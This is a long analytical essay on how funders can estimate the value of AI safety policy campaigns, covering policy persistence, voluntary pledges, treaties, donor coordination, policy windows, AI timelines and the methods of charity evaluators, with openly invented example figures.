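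A measure that wins 51 per cent of the vote may have little more support than one that wins 49 per cent, but only the first becomes law. Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses, a method called regression discontinuity, is therefore close to a random experiment. Freitas-Groff estimated that passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrow losers. Most of the losers that eventually succeeded did so in the first few decades.

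Charity evaluators have often assumed that winning a policy campaign adds about five years of the policy. Freitas-Groff thinks the true average is probably at least 100. The data more firmly support 40 years, which is still eight times the usual assumption. A gap of 40 percentage points that lasts a century amounts to 40 extra years, and any years beyond those depend on what happens after that century.

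Freitas-Groff's estimate covers the effect of winning a vote that will happen anyway, after allowing for later attempts by the losing side. A funder who pays for a campaign and wouldn't try again after a loss may have a larger effect. He put the effect of a successful campaign on later policy at about 60 percentage points, but this relies on the strong assumption that winning has the same effect on the first attempt as on later ones.

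He found that policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them, with little sign that voters changed their minds or that policies built up their own support. Policies that continued to attract interest were somewhat less persistent. This counts against applying the results directly to AI, because AI law is likely to stay in the news and companies with billions of dollars at stake will keep lobbying to change it.

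Federal law may also differ from state referendums. Freitas-Groff found a similar overall pattern in a smaller sample of bills in Congress, but defeated bills often passed later in a weaker form, as happened in California. In simulations, persistence after 100 years was about a quarter lower for measures with more than 55 per cent support, since they were likely to pass eventually anyway.

The greatest difficulty is that a law can stay in force long after it stops being useful, for instance because its computing threshold is out of date. If an AI law matters only for its first ten years, a gap of 40 to 100 percentage points over that decade amounts to only four to ten extra years. The old assumption of five years would then be reasonable, although Freitas-Groff's results show it is far too low for most other laws.

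### Voluntary pledges

Voluntary measures can be easier to win than laws, but they are easier to abandon. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally wrote that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safety work fell too far behind. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026.

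Competition was part of the reason. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The pledge was therefore most likely to fail when a pause would have hurt the company most. Anthropic (2026) gave two other reasons: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without government help.

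People also disagreed about how binding Anthropic's policy had been. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment on more than a dozen occasions. A company can settle such a dispute by rewriting its policy, but a developer that wants to escape a statute has to persuade a court or a legislature.

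The pledge still achieved something before it ended. Anthropic reports that it built better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons because of the policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. It also believes that such frameworks informed SB 53. This is a company's assessment of its own policy, but SB 53 does now require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and that part of the policy has outlasted the promise to pause.

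The White House accord of September 2026 is too recent to have a track record, and its year-end deadline for hiring outside auditors will be an early test. Until then, a funder might assume it will last about as long as Anthropic's pledge did, or less if compliance becomes expensive.

### Treaties that ended

Even binding agreements can be fragile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, came into force in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

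The INF Treaty lasted 31 years and New START lasted 15, both far longer than Anthropic's pledge. But they lacked some of the protection that an ordinary statute has. Repealing a federal law usually takes both chambers of Congress and the President, while either party could leave the INF Treaty with six months' notice. New START allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021. A statute generally stays in force after people lose interest in it, but a treaty with an end date lapses. Freitas-Groff's results are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI treaty would last.

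A treaty's benefits can outlive it. When the INF Treaty ended, both countries became free to build new missiles, but this did not restore the ones they had destroyed. An agreement to pause AI development might have fewer lasting benefits if developers kept their chips and could resume at once, though it would have more if researchers used the pause to make advanced AI safer.

### How far to soften the step

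When a bill comes close to passing, a reasonable starting point is that a failed campaign is worth a few per cent of the bill's full value, with a real chance that it does harm. SB 53 kept only the milder parts of SB 1047, and the earlier campaign deserves only some of the credit for them. A failed campaign for a bill that nobody notices is probably worth nothing. The assumption that success lasts needs a larger correction, because a funder should count only the extra years in which a law is both in force and useful. For an AI statute, that might be five or ten years instead of several decades.

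Suppose half of the strong bill's 100 units would come about without the campaign, and failure is worth 6 units. The difference between winning and losing is then 44 units instead of 100. For a funder adding money to an existing campaign, the step curve therefore overstates the value of a higher chance of passing by a factor of about 2.3. This is 0.7 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, too little to change most rankings.

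Correcting for the value of failure can reverse a funder's decision about whether to start a campaign with a 5 per cent chance of success. The campaign is worth 8.2 units if failure is worth 6, but −3.2 if failure is worth −6.

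## Should funders concentrate, coordinate or wait?

A funder has 100 units of money to divide between two campaigns for AI licensing laws, each of which needs exactly 100 units to win. Giving all 100 to one campaign gets a law passed, while splitting the money evenly wins neither. Splitting is better if returns are logarithmic. For example, if each campaign has already received 50 units and each doubling of its total funding does 100 units of good, giving 50 to each does 200 units of good, while giving all 100 to one does about 158. These numbers are invented, as are those below unless a source is named.

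### When to split a budget

When returns diminish, the funder should move money to the campaign where the next dollar does more good, until it would do equal good in either. If returns are logarithmic, total spending on each campaign, including other people's, should be proportional to its importance times its tractability. A law that matters twice as much as another and is equally tractable should receive twice as much in total.

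When each extra dollar given to a campaign achieves more than the last, equalising marginal returns across two campaigns is the worst way to divide a budget. Each dollar moved to the campaign that is ahead gains more there than it loses in the other, so the funder should keep moving money until one campaign has all of it.

Many campaigns probably have increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. The licensing law that needed $50 million of routine work, plus an unknown amount between $1 million and $1 billion to overcome resistance, is an example. Suppose a funder could support two such laws and neither had other funders. With $80 million, backing one gives it a 49 per cent chance of passing, while splitting the money gives neither any chance. With $200 million, backing one gives it a 73 per cent chance, while splitting gives each a 57 per cent chance, or 1.13 laws passed in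 expectation. Splitting becomes better at about $116 million, slightly more than the $100 million needed for routine work on both.

When a budget is too small for two campaigns, not knowing which is better is a weak reason to split it, because picking one at random would at least give that campaign a chance. Whether to split should depend more on how the laws interact. If either law would be enough alone, splitting the $200 million raises the chance of success only from 73 to 81 per cent, assuming the outcomes are independent. If two countries must both pass a law for either to work, splitting gives a 32 per cent chance of success, while concentrating gives no chance.

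Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators are badly placed to notice such cases, because they predict the return on the next dollar from the return on past ones. They imagine a farmer who needs two people to lift a heavy rock. The first worker achieves nothing alone, so a farmer who judged the next worker by the first would never hire anyone. Their historical example is footbinding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. An evaluator measuring progress shortly before that point would have found little. Both the farmer and a funder should instead compare what groups of different sizes could achieve. A funder who can't afford the whole campaign also has to find partners.

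### Allies who wait for each other

Funders can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing. *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (Dietz, 2019) describes two donors who can each support either GiveDirectly, which gives cash to extremely poor people, or a group lobbying to remove immigration restrictions. Each donation to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. Two donations to the lobbying group lift millions out, but one alone achieves nothing. If each donor expects the other to choose GiveDirectly, each does the most good by choosing it too, and together they lift two people out of poverty instead of millions.

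Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete rather than mistaken. Individuals should do the most good they can, but a group should also do the most good it can together. These obligations never conflict, because if a group has achieved its best possible outcome, no member could have improved it by acting differently. But as the two donors show, a group can fall short of its best outcome even when each member does the most good they can given what the others do. Dietz suggests that the donors use "team reasoning", in which each asks what the group should do and then does their part if the others seem likely to do theirs.

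That proviso may make team reasoning redundant. Broi cites Browne's argument that anyone confident enough in the others to reason as a team already has an ordinary reason to join them. Real examples are also hard to find. Members of Giving What We Can, a community of donors, had given $25 million to charity, and Dietz asks whether that money would have done more good in the 2016 political campaigns. He concedes that it might have changed nothing, since Hillary Clinton outspent Donald Trump by about $370 million and lost.

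Even so, the game shows how confident funders must be in each other. Suppose a law would do 1,000 units of good and needs 100 units of money. Two funders have 50 units each, and each could do 100 units of good elsewhere. For each funder, backing the law does more expected good if the other is more than 10 per cent likely to join. Now divide the same money among ten funders, who could each do 20 units of good elsewhere. If they decide independently, backing the law is worthwhile only if each of the other nine is at least 65 per cent likely to join. The campaign can therefore fail because more funders have to trust each other, even though the law needs no more money.

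### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract removes most of the risk of giving when other funders might not. Funders pledge money on condition that the pledges reach a stated total, called the provision point, and get it back if the total isn't reached. If too few others pledge, a funder loses only the use of the money while it was tied up, so even someone who doubts the others can pledge at little risk.

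*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analyses the idea using the example of a streetlight. Suppose it costs 1 unit and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. If both offer nothing, neither gains by changing their offer, because neither would pay the full cost alone. But neither has reason to offer more than 0.6, so each can work out that an offer below 0.4 will never be enough, whereas a somewhat larger one might succeed and costs nothing if it fails. The paper proves that if any number of neighbours know each other's valuations and avoid such pointless offers, their contributions will pay for the streetlight whenever its total value exceeds its cost.

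The proof depends on the streetlight being all-or-nothing. In Bagnoli and Lipman's example with two streetlights, two neighbours each value the first at 1 and the second at 0.7, while one streetlight costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Both are worth building, but at least one neighbour would have to pay more than 1. That neighbour could pay 1 less and lose only the second streetlight, which they value at 0.7. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting the money in rounds, one streetlight at a time. A single law is like the case with one streetlight. Its threshold makes marginal estimates unreliable, but it also helps allies cooperate, because nobody can cut their contribution and still get most of the law.

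The neighbours know what a streetlight costs, but funders of a political campaign can only guess how much it will take to pass a law, so they may set the provision point too low. They can recover their pledges if the fundraising fails, but not if the fundraising succeeds and the bill fails. They could reduce that risk by releasing the money in stages, for instance when a committee schedules a vote. Minimum-participation clauses in treaties similarly assure governments that enough others will take part, but don't guarantee that the policy will work.

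### Dividing the credit

If two funders were both necessary for a law worth 1,000 units, each can truthfully claim that all 1,000 depended on them. Adding these claims counts the benefit twice, but the more serious danger is that funders will use them to choose projects. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) describes two donors with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or separately fund two $1,000 projects that do 10 units each. If each donor expects the other to support the joint project, each will count 15 units for joining it and only 10 for funding a separate one, so together they will do 15 units of good instead of 20. This is the opposite of Dietz's trap because the donors do less good by cooperating.

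Sempere recommends the Shapley value, a method from game theory that gives each participant the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could have joined. The shares always add up to the total. In the joint project, each donor gets 7.5 units, less than the 10 available separately.

When a law has a funding threshold, Shapley values can differ greatly from the usual counterfactual estimates. Suppose a law worth 1,000 units of benefit needs 90 units of funding, and three funders give 60, 30 and 30. The law would fail without the largest funder, so that funder's counterfactual effect is the full 1,000. Each smaller funder has no counterfactual effect, because the law would pass without either one, though not without both. If the funders are added one at a time, the largest brings the total to at least 90 in four of the six possible orders, and each smaller funder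 does so in one. Their Shapley values are therefore about 667, 167 and 167.

Those shares seem fair, but they can be bad guides to action. Suppose one of the smaller funders could do 100 units of good elsewhere. If the other two funders have already committed their money, the law will pass without its contribution, so it should spend its money elsewhere, even though its share of 167 is higher than 100. Shares can mislead in the opposite direction in Sempere's example. Once one donor has irrevocably paid for half of the joint project, the other should fund the rest, because that adds 15 units of good, compared with 10 elsewhere, even though its share is only 7.5.

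Defenders of the Shapley value reply that the calculation should treat settled decisions as fixed and divide credit only among people still deciding. This gives the right answer in both cases, but when only one person is left to decide, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual effect. A better defence is that large funders deal with each other repeatedly, so few decisions are really settled, and a funder that always waits for others to pay first teaches them to hold back.

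The shares also depend on how we count the participants. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million on vaccination and an NGO that spends $100,000 on reminders, which lead to another 500,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as one participant, the NGO's cost per vaccination is $0.40. If it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the cost is $2.20. A law raises the same difficulty, because Congress could count as one participant or 535. In *Shapley values II*, Sempere (2020) outlines a theorem showing that every method of dividing credit is unsatisfactory in some way. Côté and Steuwer accept the Shapley value in principle but think donors never have enough information to calculate it.

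Shapley values are probably most useful when allies negotiate in advance over how much each should pay. A funder deciding whether to contribute should predict how the others will respond.

### Policy windows

Allies who agree on a target must still choose when to spend. The political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people working on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that the problems officials worried about, the proposals specialists refined and the political mood developed largely separately. A policy window opens when a crisis or an election lets advocates bring all three together, and it usually closes soon.

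The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fit this description. Reformers had been promoting the first since 1933, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but Congress passed each law only after a medicine had caused a disaster.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found a similar pattern across many policies. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) traced decades of press coverage and congressional hearings on subjects such as nuclear power and smoking, and described long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. *The Politics of Attention* (2005) examined yearly changes in US federal budget authority since the 1940s across about 60 categories. Most changes were very small and a few were enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would predict. Hearings and new bills showed a milder version of the pattern. Baumgartner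 and Jones explain that budgets need more agreement than hearings or new bills do, which holds back change until the pressure for it is strong enough.

Patterns in budget data may not apply to statutes, and a small budget category can double for mundane reasons. The data show that large jumps happen, but not when the next one will come. Still, they suggest that a year without progress is weak evidence against a campaign, and that spending the same amount every year is unlikely to be the best plan.

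### Saving or preparing

The case for saving is that the same money may achieve much more during a policy window. Broi pointed out that a funder facing a threshold may have to save up anyway. Saved money can also go to whichever bill Congress takes up.

But a funder can't get a bill drafted in a week or earn a senator's trust with cash alone. Suppose that the chance of winning in a window is the money spent on preparation multiplied by the cash still available, divided by 10,000. A funder with 100 units who spends half on preparation has a 25 per cent chance. One who spends 80 has a 16 per cent chance, and one who saves everything has none. The formula is crude, but it reflects how preparation and cash are each worth little without the other.

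Staying prepared also costs money. If a team costs 5 units a year, the 50 units of cash in this example will run out after ten years without a window. A small permanent staff with a large reserve therefore suits a long wait, and a larger staff suits a window that seems close. Coefficient Giving's early support for housing campaigners was a bet on preparation that succeeded only because legislators later became interested.

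### The deadline set by AI progress

For most laws, waiting delays the benefits. An AI law may also have a deadline, after which it could no longer prevent the harm it was meant to stop. For example, a ban on superintelligence is useless once someone has built it and lost control of it.

The table is based on the assumptions that a window has a 10 per cent chance of opening each year, that the deadline has a constant yearly chance of arriving, and that a campaign is three times as likely to succeed during a window as it is now.

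| Even chance that the deadline arrives within | Chance that a window opens first | Value of waiting ÷ value of campaigning now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28% | 0.8 |
| 5 years | 46% | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 62% | 1.9 |
| 20 years | 77% | 2.3 |

A funder who expects the deadline within about two years should campaign now, despite the poor odds, and funders who expect it later should wait. If the law takes two years to come into effect, each funder's better option stays the same, but both options lose half their value on the shortest timetable. A funder who expects that timetable might do better to support a measure that takes effect immediately.

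Forecasts differ by more than the rows of the table do. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 10 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and an even chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the even chance in 2060. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same achievement, the researchers put the even chance in 2116. By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described AI far beyond human ability arriving within three years, though some of them thought a later date more likely.

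The survey is three years old, and rapid progress since then is a reason to give its latest dates less weight. None of these forecasts is a direct estimate of the deadline. It could be too late for a licensing law well before machines surpass people at everything, for example if a developer has already released dangerous models that anyone can copy. Such a law could also still be useful long after machines surpass people.

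The AI progress that brings the deadline closer also causes the incidents that alarm voters and open windows. If the chance of a window were 30 per cent a year instead of 10, waiting would be worth 1.8 times as much as campaigning now, even on the two-year timetable. But a funder can't count on a warning, because the first serious accident could be the catastrophe itself.

A window for legislation may already be open. The incidents of summer 2026 made the problem prominent, several bills are ready, and the election changed who controls Congress. Funders have little reason to wait before supporting measures that the President might sign, such as a narrow safety provision in the defence bill. For a licensing law that he would veto, the next chance may come when his successor takes office in January 2029, just over two years away. The probability that the deadline arrives before then is about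 50 per cent on the shortest timetable in the table and about 7 per cent on the longest.

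## What would a revised framework look like, and would it change the rankings?

A funder who decides not to wait still has to choose among options, which may include a licensing campaign, a treaty campaign and technical research, which has no threshold. Critics of the three-factor framework have suggested using it only for a first look at problems, replacing one of its factors, or abandoning it for direct estimates.

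### Proposals for repair and replacement

The mildest change is to keep the three factors but use them only to decide which problems deserve closer study. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, already does this, according to its *Our methodology*. It compares problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness, then judges solutions with other tools, such as cost-effectiveness analysis, randomised trials and forecasting. This approach is quick and suits fields with many separate projects, where returns are probably smooth. But a funder may reject a problem at the first stage because its only good solution has a threshold, and never examine that solution.

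The way an advocate describes a problem can also distort a first assessment. Kwa argued that tractability seldom varies by more than a factor of a hundred. Suppose an advocate changes the description of the problem from the release of dangerous models to making AI go well for all future generations. The broader problem might count as a thousand times as important but attract little more spending. A funder who follows Kwa's rule would cut tractability by a factor of a hundred at most, so the score would rise at least tenfold, although the money would pay for the same licensing campaign.

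Leverage, which MacAskill and colleagues propose in place of neglectedness, can handle increasing returns but depends on the total work needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70 per cent chance that a licensing law can be achieved with between $10 million and $10 billion of campaigning, and that others will spend $200 million. If the amount needed is log-uniformly distributed over that range, another $10 million raises the chance of success by about 0.5 percentage points, and leverage is about 7. If the upper limit is $100 billion instead, the gain falls by a quarter, but leverage rises to 53. The product of the factors is still correct, because the higher leverage is offset by the problem being harder overall. But a funder who looked only at leverage would think the campaign had become a much better use of money.

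John Halstead, then at Founders Pledge, argued in 2019 that for important decisions funders should skip the factors and directly estimate how much good an extra dollar does. He reasoned that anyone who can fill in all three of the 80,000 Hours ratios already knows that figure, so they don't need to calculate neglectedness. He kept a rougher version of the framework for cases where a direct estimate is too hard. The funder first compares problems by size and existing spending, then asks whether political opposition, weak incentives or the need for coordination would overturn the result. Halstead acknowledged that this version assumes diminishing returns, which a direct estimate does not.

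One of his examples concerns policy change. The economist Lant Pritchett supposed that the world's economists had cost about $300 billion over 50 years and achieved nothing except helping to persuade China to change its economic strategy, which produced about $14 trillion of extra output. If they made that change 4 percentage points more likely, they returned about $1.90 per dollar, slightly more than the $1.72 from a well-studied programme for very poor households. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of how neglected economics is. But Pritchett chose one of the largest economic successes in history after it had happened, and a funder comparing proposed AI laws doesn't know which of them will matter.

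Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, proposed another alternative in 2016. He thought the three factors suited broad causes but not the specific projects that donors pay for. For a project, he recommended starting from what past spending had achieved, then adjusting for the strength of the evidence and for reasons why future spending might achieve less or more. This keeps a funder from giving a guess the same weight as a measured result. The method works badly for a campaign that has not yet passed a law, because its measured achievement may be nothing, like that of the first worker at Côté and Steuwer's rock. It would be better to start from the record of similar campaigns, including those that failed.

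### A combined procedure

The following procedure combines these proposals, though none of their authors has suggested it. The funder uses the three factors to help choose a problem, then estimates the value of a particular grant directly.

1. Name the institutional outcome, such as "Congress requires approval before the release of the most capable models by the end of 2029". "Better AI governance" is too vague to have a probability.
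2. Estimate how much the grant changes the chance of that outcome, using a return curve that fits the stage of the campaign.
3. Multiply by the chance that the policy works once adopted.
4. Multiply by the good it does if it works.
5. Multiply by the share of that good that would not have come anyway.
6. Add the value that a failed campaign leaves behind, which may be negative.
7. Check that the grant and other people's money together reach the smallest scale at which the campaign could succeed.

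A log-uniform curve suits the second step early in a campaign. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, reports that Max Dalton used the same approach for a rough estimate, which suggested that carefully targeted research into neglected diseases could do more good per dollar than the best direct health programmes. When a bill is close to a vote, a count of undecided senators works better, and for a treaty the funder has to combine the chances that several governments will agree.

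The sixth step depends on whether the campaign would happen without the grant. Let Δp be the change in the chance of adoption, G the product of steps 3 to 5, and F the value left by failure. Money added to an existing campaign is worth

Δp × (G − F)

because each extra chance of success replaces a chance of failure. Starting a campaign that nobody else would run is worth

Δp × G + (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance of adoption with the campaign.

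### Three ways to spend $10 million

Suppose a funder has $10 million to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. All the figures are invented, and "points" are percentage points.

| Option | Rise in chance of adoption | Chance it works | Cut in risk if it works | Share that would not have come anyway | Expected cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 0.5 points | 60% | 2 points | 50% | 0.003 points |
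| Treaty | 0.05 points | 40% | 10 points | 80% | 0.0016 points |
| Research (smooth returns) | – | – | – | – | 0.002 points |

Licensing comes first, then research, then the treaty. The 0.5 points for licensing match the curve used above to illustrate leverage. The treaty's 0.05 points could come from a similar curve if others will spend $20 million, the cost of success lies between $10 million and $30 billion, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that money could secure the treaty at all. Informed people could easily put that chance at 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, which would change the treaty's 0.05 points tenfold in either direction.

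| Treaty's rise in chance of adoption | Treaty's expected cut in risk | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 points | 0.00016 points | Licensing, research, treaty |
| 0.05 points | 0.0016 points | Licensing, research, treaty |
| 0.5 points | 0.016 points | Treaty, licensing, research |

At the top of the range, the treaty is more than five times as good as licensing. A much smaller rise in its chances would still change the rankings, since it overtakes research at 0.063 points and licensing at 0.094 points, and nobody can estimate a treaty's chances that precisely.

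If the three values in the table are equally likely, their average is 0.185 points. The treaty would then be expected to cut risk by 0.0059 points, about twice as much as licensing, although it ranks last if the middle value is correct. A funder who could find out which value was correct before spending would choose the treaty in the best case and licensing otherwise. This would raise the expected cut in risk to 0.0073 points, about a quarter more, so paying for some investigation first could be well worthwhile.

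To see whether the procedure changes the ranking, suppose the world spends $2 million a year on the treaty, $50 million on licensing and $200 million on the research, and the research could at best remove 5 points of risk. A funder who assumes equal tractability would divide each option's importance by its spending. The treaty would then look 125 times as good as licensing, whereas the direct estimate makes it about half as good. This is a large difference, equal to 4.7 points on the 80,000 Hours scale. Most of it would disappear if the funder reduced the treaty's tractability to reflect its 1 per cent chance of being achievable, so the procedure is useful mainly because it makes the funder consider that chance.

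The direct estimates vary much less. In every row of the table, the best option is less than 20 times as good as the worst, which 80,000 Hours would treat as roughly a close call.

These figures leave out the last two steps. For licensing, G is 0.6 points. Suppose a failed campaign leads to a disclosure law that cuts risk by 0.02 points. A grant to an existing campaign is then worth 0.0029 points instead of 0.003, but starting a new campaign with a 0.5 per cent chance of success is worth 0.023 points, more than seven times the original figure. If failure instead raises risk by 0.02 points, starting the campaign raises expected risk by 0.017 points.

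A funding threshold can also change the rankings. If the licensing grant achieves nothing unless partners contribute another $40 million, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they will, the grant's value falls to 0.0015 points, just below the treaty's. An assurance contract would return the money if the partners didn't join, so each dollar spent would be worth as much as before.

### How funders assess policy work

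80,000 Hours applies the three-factor framework to problems rather than bills. In April 2025, it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It based this decision largely on how soon AGI might arrive, not on a comparison of particular policies.

Coefficient Giving comes closest to the combined procedure. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* explains that the organisation measures benefits in units equal to giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and values a year of healthy life at about 100,000 units. It aims to do at least 2,000 units of good per dollar, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. A campaign that will probably fail can still meet this standard, for example if it has a 10 per cent chance of achieving 30,000 units per dollar.

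One of its examples is a cheap scanner for detecting lead in paint. The scanner helps only if official bodies validate it, national regulators use it and those regulators then succeed in reducing the lead in paint. Coefficient Giving multiplied its estimates for these steps and expected the project to reduce the worldwide harm from lead by 0.16 per cent, or about 6,500 units per dollar at a cost of $350,000. The method is most developed for global health, where Coefficient Giving has more data to check its estimates against than exist for AI policy. According to a copy of its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance on a grants website, the call closed in January 2026 and staff would spend more of their time looking for critical gaps.

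Founders Pledge has moved away from explicit estimates for work that affects the long-term future. It used to score grants in "Petrov points", each equal to improving the value of the whole future by a hundred-millionth of a per cent per million dollars. According to its *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities*, this took too much staff time, and the estimates were subjective and hard to explain. It now compares charities in pairs and converts the results into ratings with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players. A new charity starts with 1,000 points and gains more for beating a high-rated charity than a low-rated one. Founders Pledge treats a gap of 200 points as a tenfold difference in impact.

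Pairwise comparison is easier than estimating absolute impact, but it records only which charity is better, not by how much. A charity gains the same number of points for being slightly better than a rival as for being a hundred times better, so the tenfold conversion is a convention rather than a measurement. The ratings also can't show whether the best available campaign is worth funding.

Founders Pledge directed more than $1 million to five AI projects in the first half of 2026. Its write-up, *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), justifies the grants by citing regulators' limited ability to test models and the risk that governments will dismantle the institutions they have built. One grant gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to defend the UK's AI safety work, including its AI Security Institute. Founders Pledge argues that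 defending these institutions now would cost far less than rebuilding them later. The published case identifies a clear institutional outcome and a counterfactual, but it doesn't estimate how much the grant changes the institutions' chance of survival.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, measures reductions in risk in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars, according to Founders Pledge. Scaling up the invented example in proportion would give licensing a score of 30, research 20 and the treaty 16. But when a law has a threshold, there is no reason to expect a billion dollars to achieve a hundred times as much as $10 million. When reporting on its own work in 2025, Rethink Priorities mainly described its output and the immediate effects. It was developing a system to track later effects and planned to present results in 2026.

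### Published assessments of AI advocacy

Rethink Priorities also commissioned *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, a review of the field published in September 2025. Dickens, who wrote it, stresses that the views are his own. He recommends advocacy over both technical and policy research, mainly because advocacy is more neglected. According to the summary, turning safety proposals into law and practice receives less than a tenth as much funding as research. Dickens also cites an estimate that three times as many people research AI governance as advocate for it.

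This relies heavily on neglectedness, the factor that works worst for laws, and Dickens himself warned in 2016 against using the three factors to judge specific projects. He does consider tractability, arguing that California nearly enacted SB 1047, the public favours regulation, and peaceful protests have usually won support instead of losing it. But his case for protecting animals from the effects of AI assumes that cost-effectiveness "maybe scales with the inverse of the amount invested", and *Where I am donating in 2025* (2025) repeats the argument. That assumption is a reasonable first guess for a field of many projects, but not for a single bill.

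The most detailed assessment of a single campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, co-written by lgonza, a forum contributor. By May 2026, 125 members of British legislatures had signed ControlAI's statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About three staff recruited them over 16 months, through more than 160 meetings. The authors compare this with eight other British campaigns, including Zero Hour, which won the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill in about five and a half years. They conclude that ControlAI is among the best options for donors worried about extinction. They declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

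The comparison is good evidence that ControlAI recruits supporters quickly, but a donor needs to know how much those supporters raise the chance of a law. Only about 46 of the 650 members of the House of Commons are signatories. The House had not yet considered a cross-party amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. By one count, ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

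Estimates for protest are more speculative. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the group, which campaigns for a global pause, costs about £100,000 a year to run and that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. It also describes a scenario in which a march of a million people forces the prime minister to open negotiations for a pause. A commenter on the piece calculated that attendance would reach about 10,000 by February 2029 if the trend continued. At that rate, it wouldn't reach a million until about 2033.

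Individual donors have little information to guide their giving. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists American non-profits that can lobby more freely than ordinary charities, but a reader replied that it was hard to tell which were most effective or most in need of money. None of these assessments estimates what it costs to raise an AI law's chance of passing by a percentage point, the figure the procedure most needs.

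### Invented precision

Founders Pledge warns against "spurious rigor", in which a system looks quantitative but its numbers are made up. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former GiveWell analyst, makes the same complaint about what it calls hazy probabilities. We know from experience that a tossed coin comes up heads about half the time, but an atheist who puts the chance of an all-powerful god at 2 per cent probably couldn't explain why it isn't 0.5 or 4 per cent.

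The essay also argues that a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution, which directly challenges the assumption of log-uniform difficulty. Suppose the cost of the licensing law were equally likely to be any dollar amount between $10 million and $10 billion, rather than to fall within any doubling in that range. The same grant would then add 0.07 points to the chance of success instead of 0.5, and licensing would drop from first place to last. Cotton-Barratt has a good reason for preferring the log-uniform curve, since a funder this ignorant should take small costs as seriously as large ones. But the ranking then depends on a judgement about how to represent ignorance.

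Defenders of explicit estimates reply that a funder has to guess whether or not it writes the guess down. If the other figures in the example are right, anyone who prefers licensing to research is acting as though the grant raises the law's chance of passing by more than 0.33 points. Stating this break-even figure gives critics something specific to dispute.

Using break-even figures also requires less precision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the survival of the UK's AI Security Institute cuts catastrophic risk by 0.1 points, but half of that reduction would happen without it. A $100,000 grant to defend the institute would reduce risk as much per dollar as licensing if it raised the institute's chance of survival by 0.06 points. A funder who thinks the true increase is between 0.5 and 5 points can make the grant without settling on a number. The method doesn't help when the plausible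 range includes the break-even point, as it does for the treaty.

### The optimiser's curse

Explicit estimates can also mislead a funder who picks the option with the highest one. Suppose ten campaigns are each worth 1 unit, and a funder's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten will almost certainly be 1.5, so the funder will expect 50% more good than the chosen campaign would do. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. It is worse for options that are harder to estimate, so a treaty is more likely than a research programme to be ranked first by mistake.

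Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation about similar options, giving less reliable estimates less weight. For example, suppose a typical $10 million grant cuts risk by 0.001 points. The funder gives 10 per cent weight to the treaty's most optimistic estimate of 0.016 points, 50 per cent to licensing's 0.003 and 80 per cent to research's 0.002, with the remaining weight on the typical grant. The adjusted values are 0.0025, 0.002 and 0.0018 points. The treaty still comes first, but its value is now 25 per cent higher than licensing's, rather than more than five times as high.

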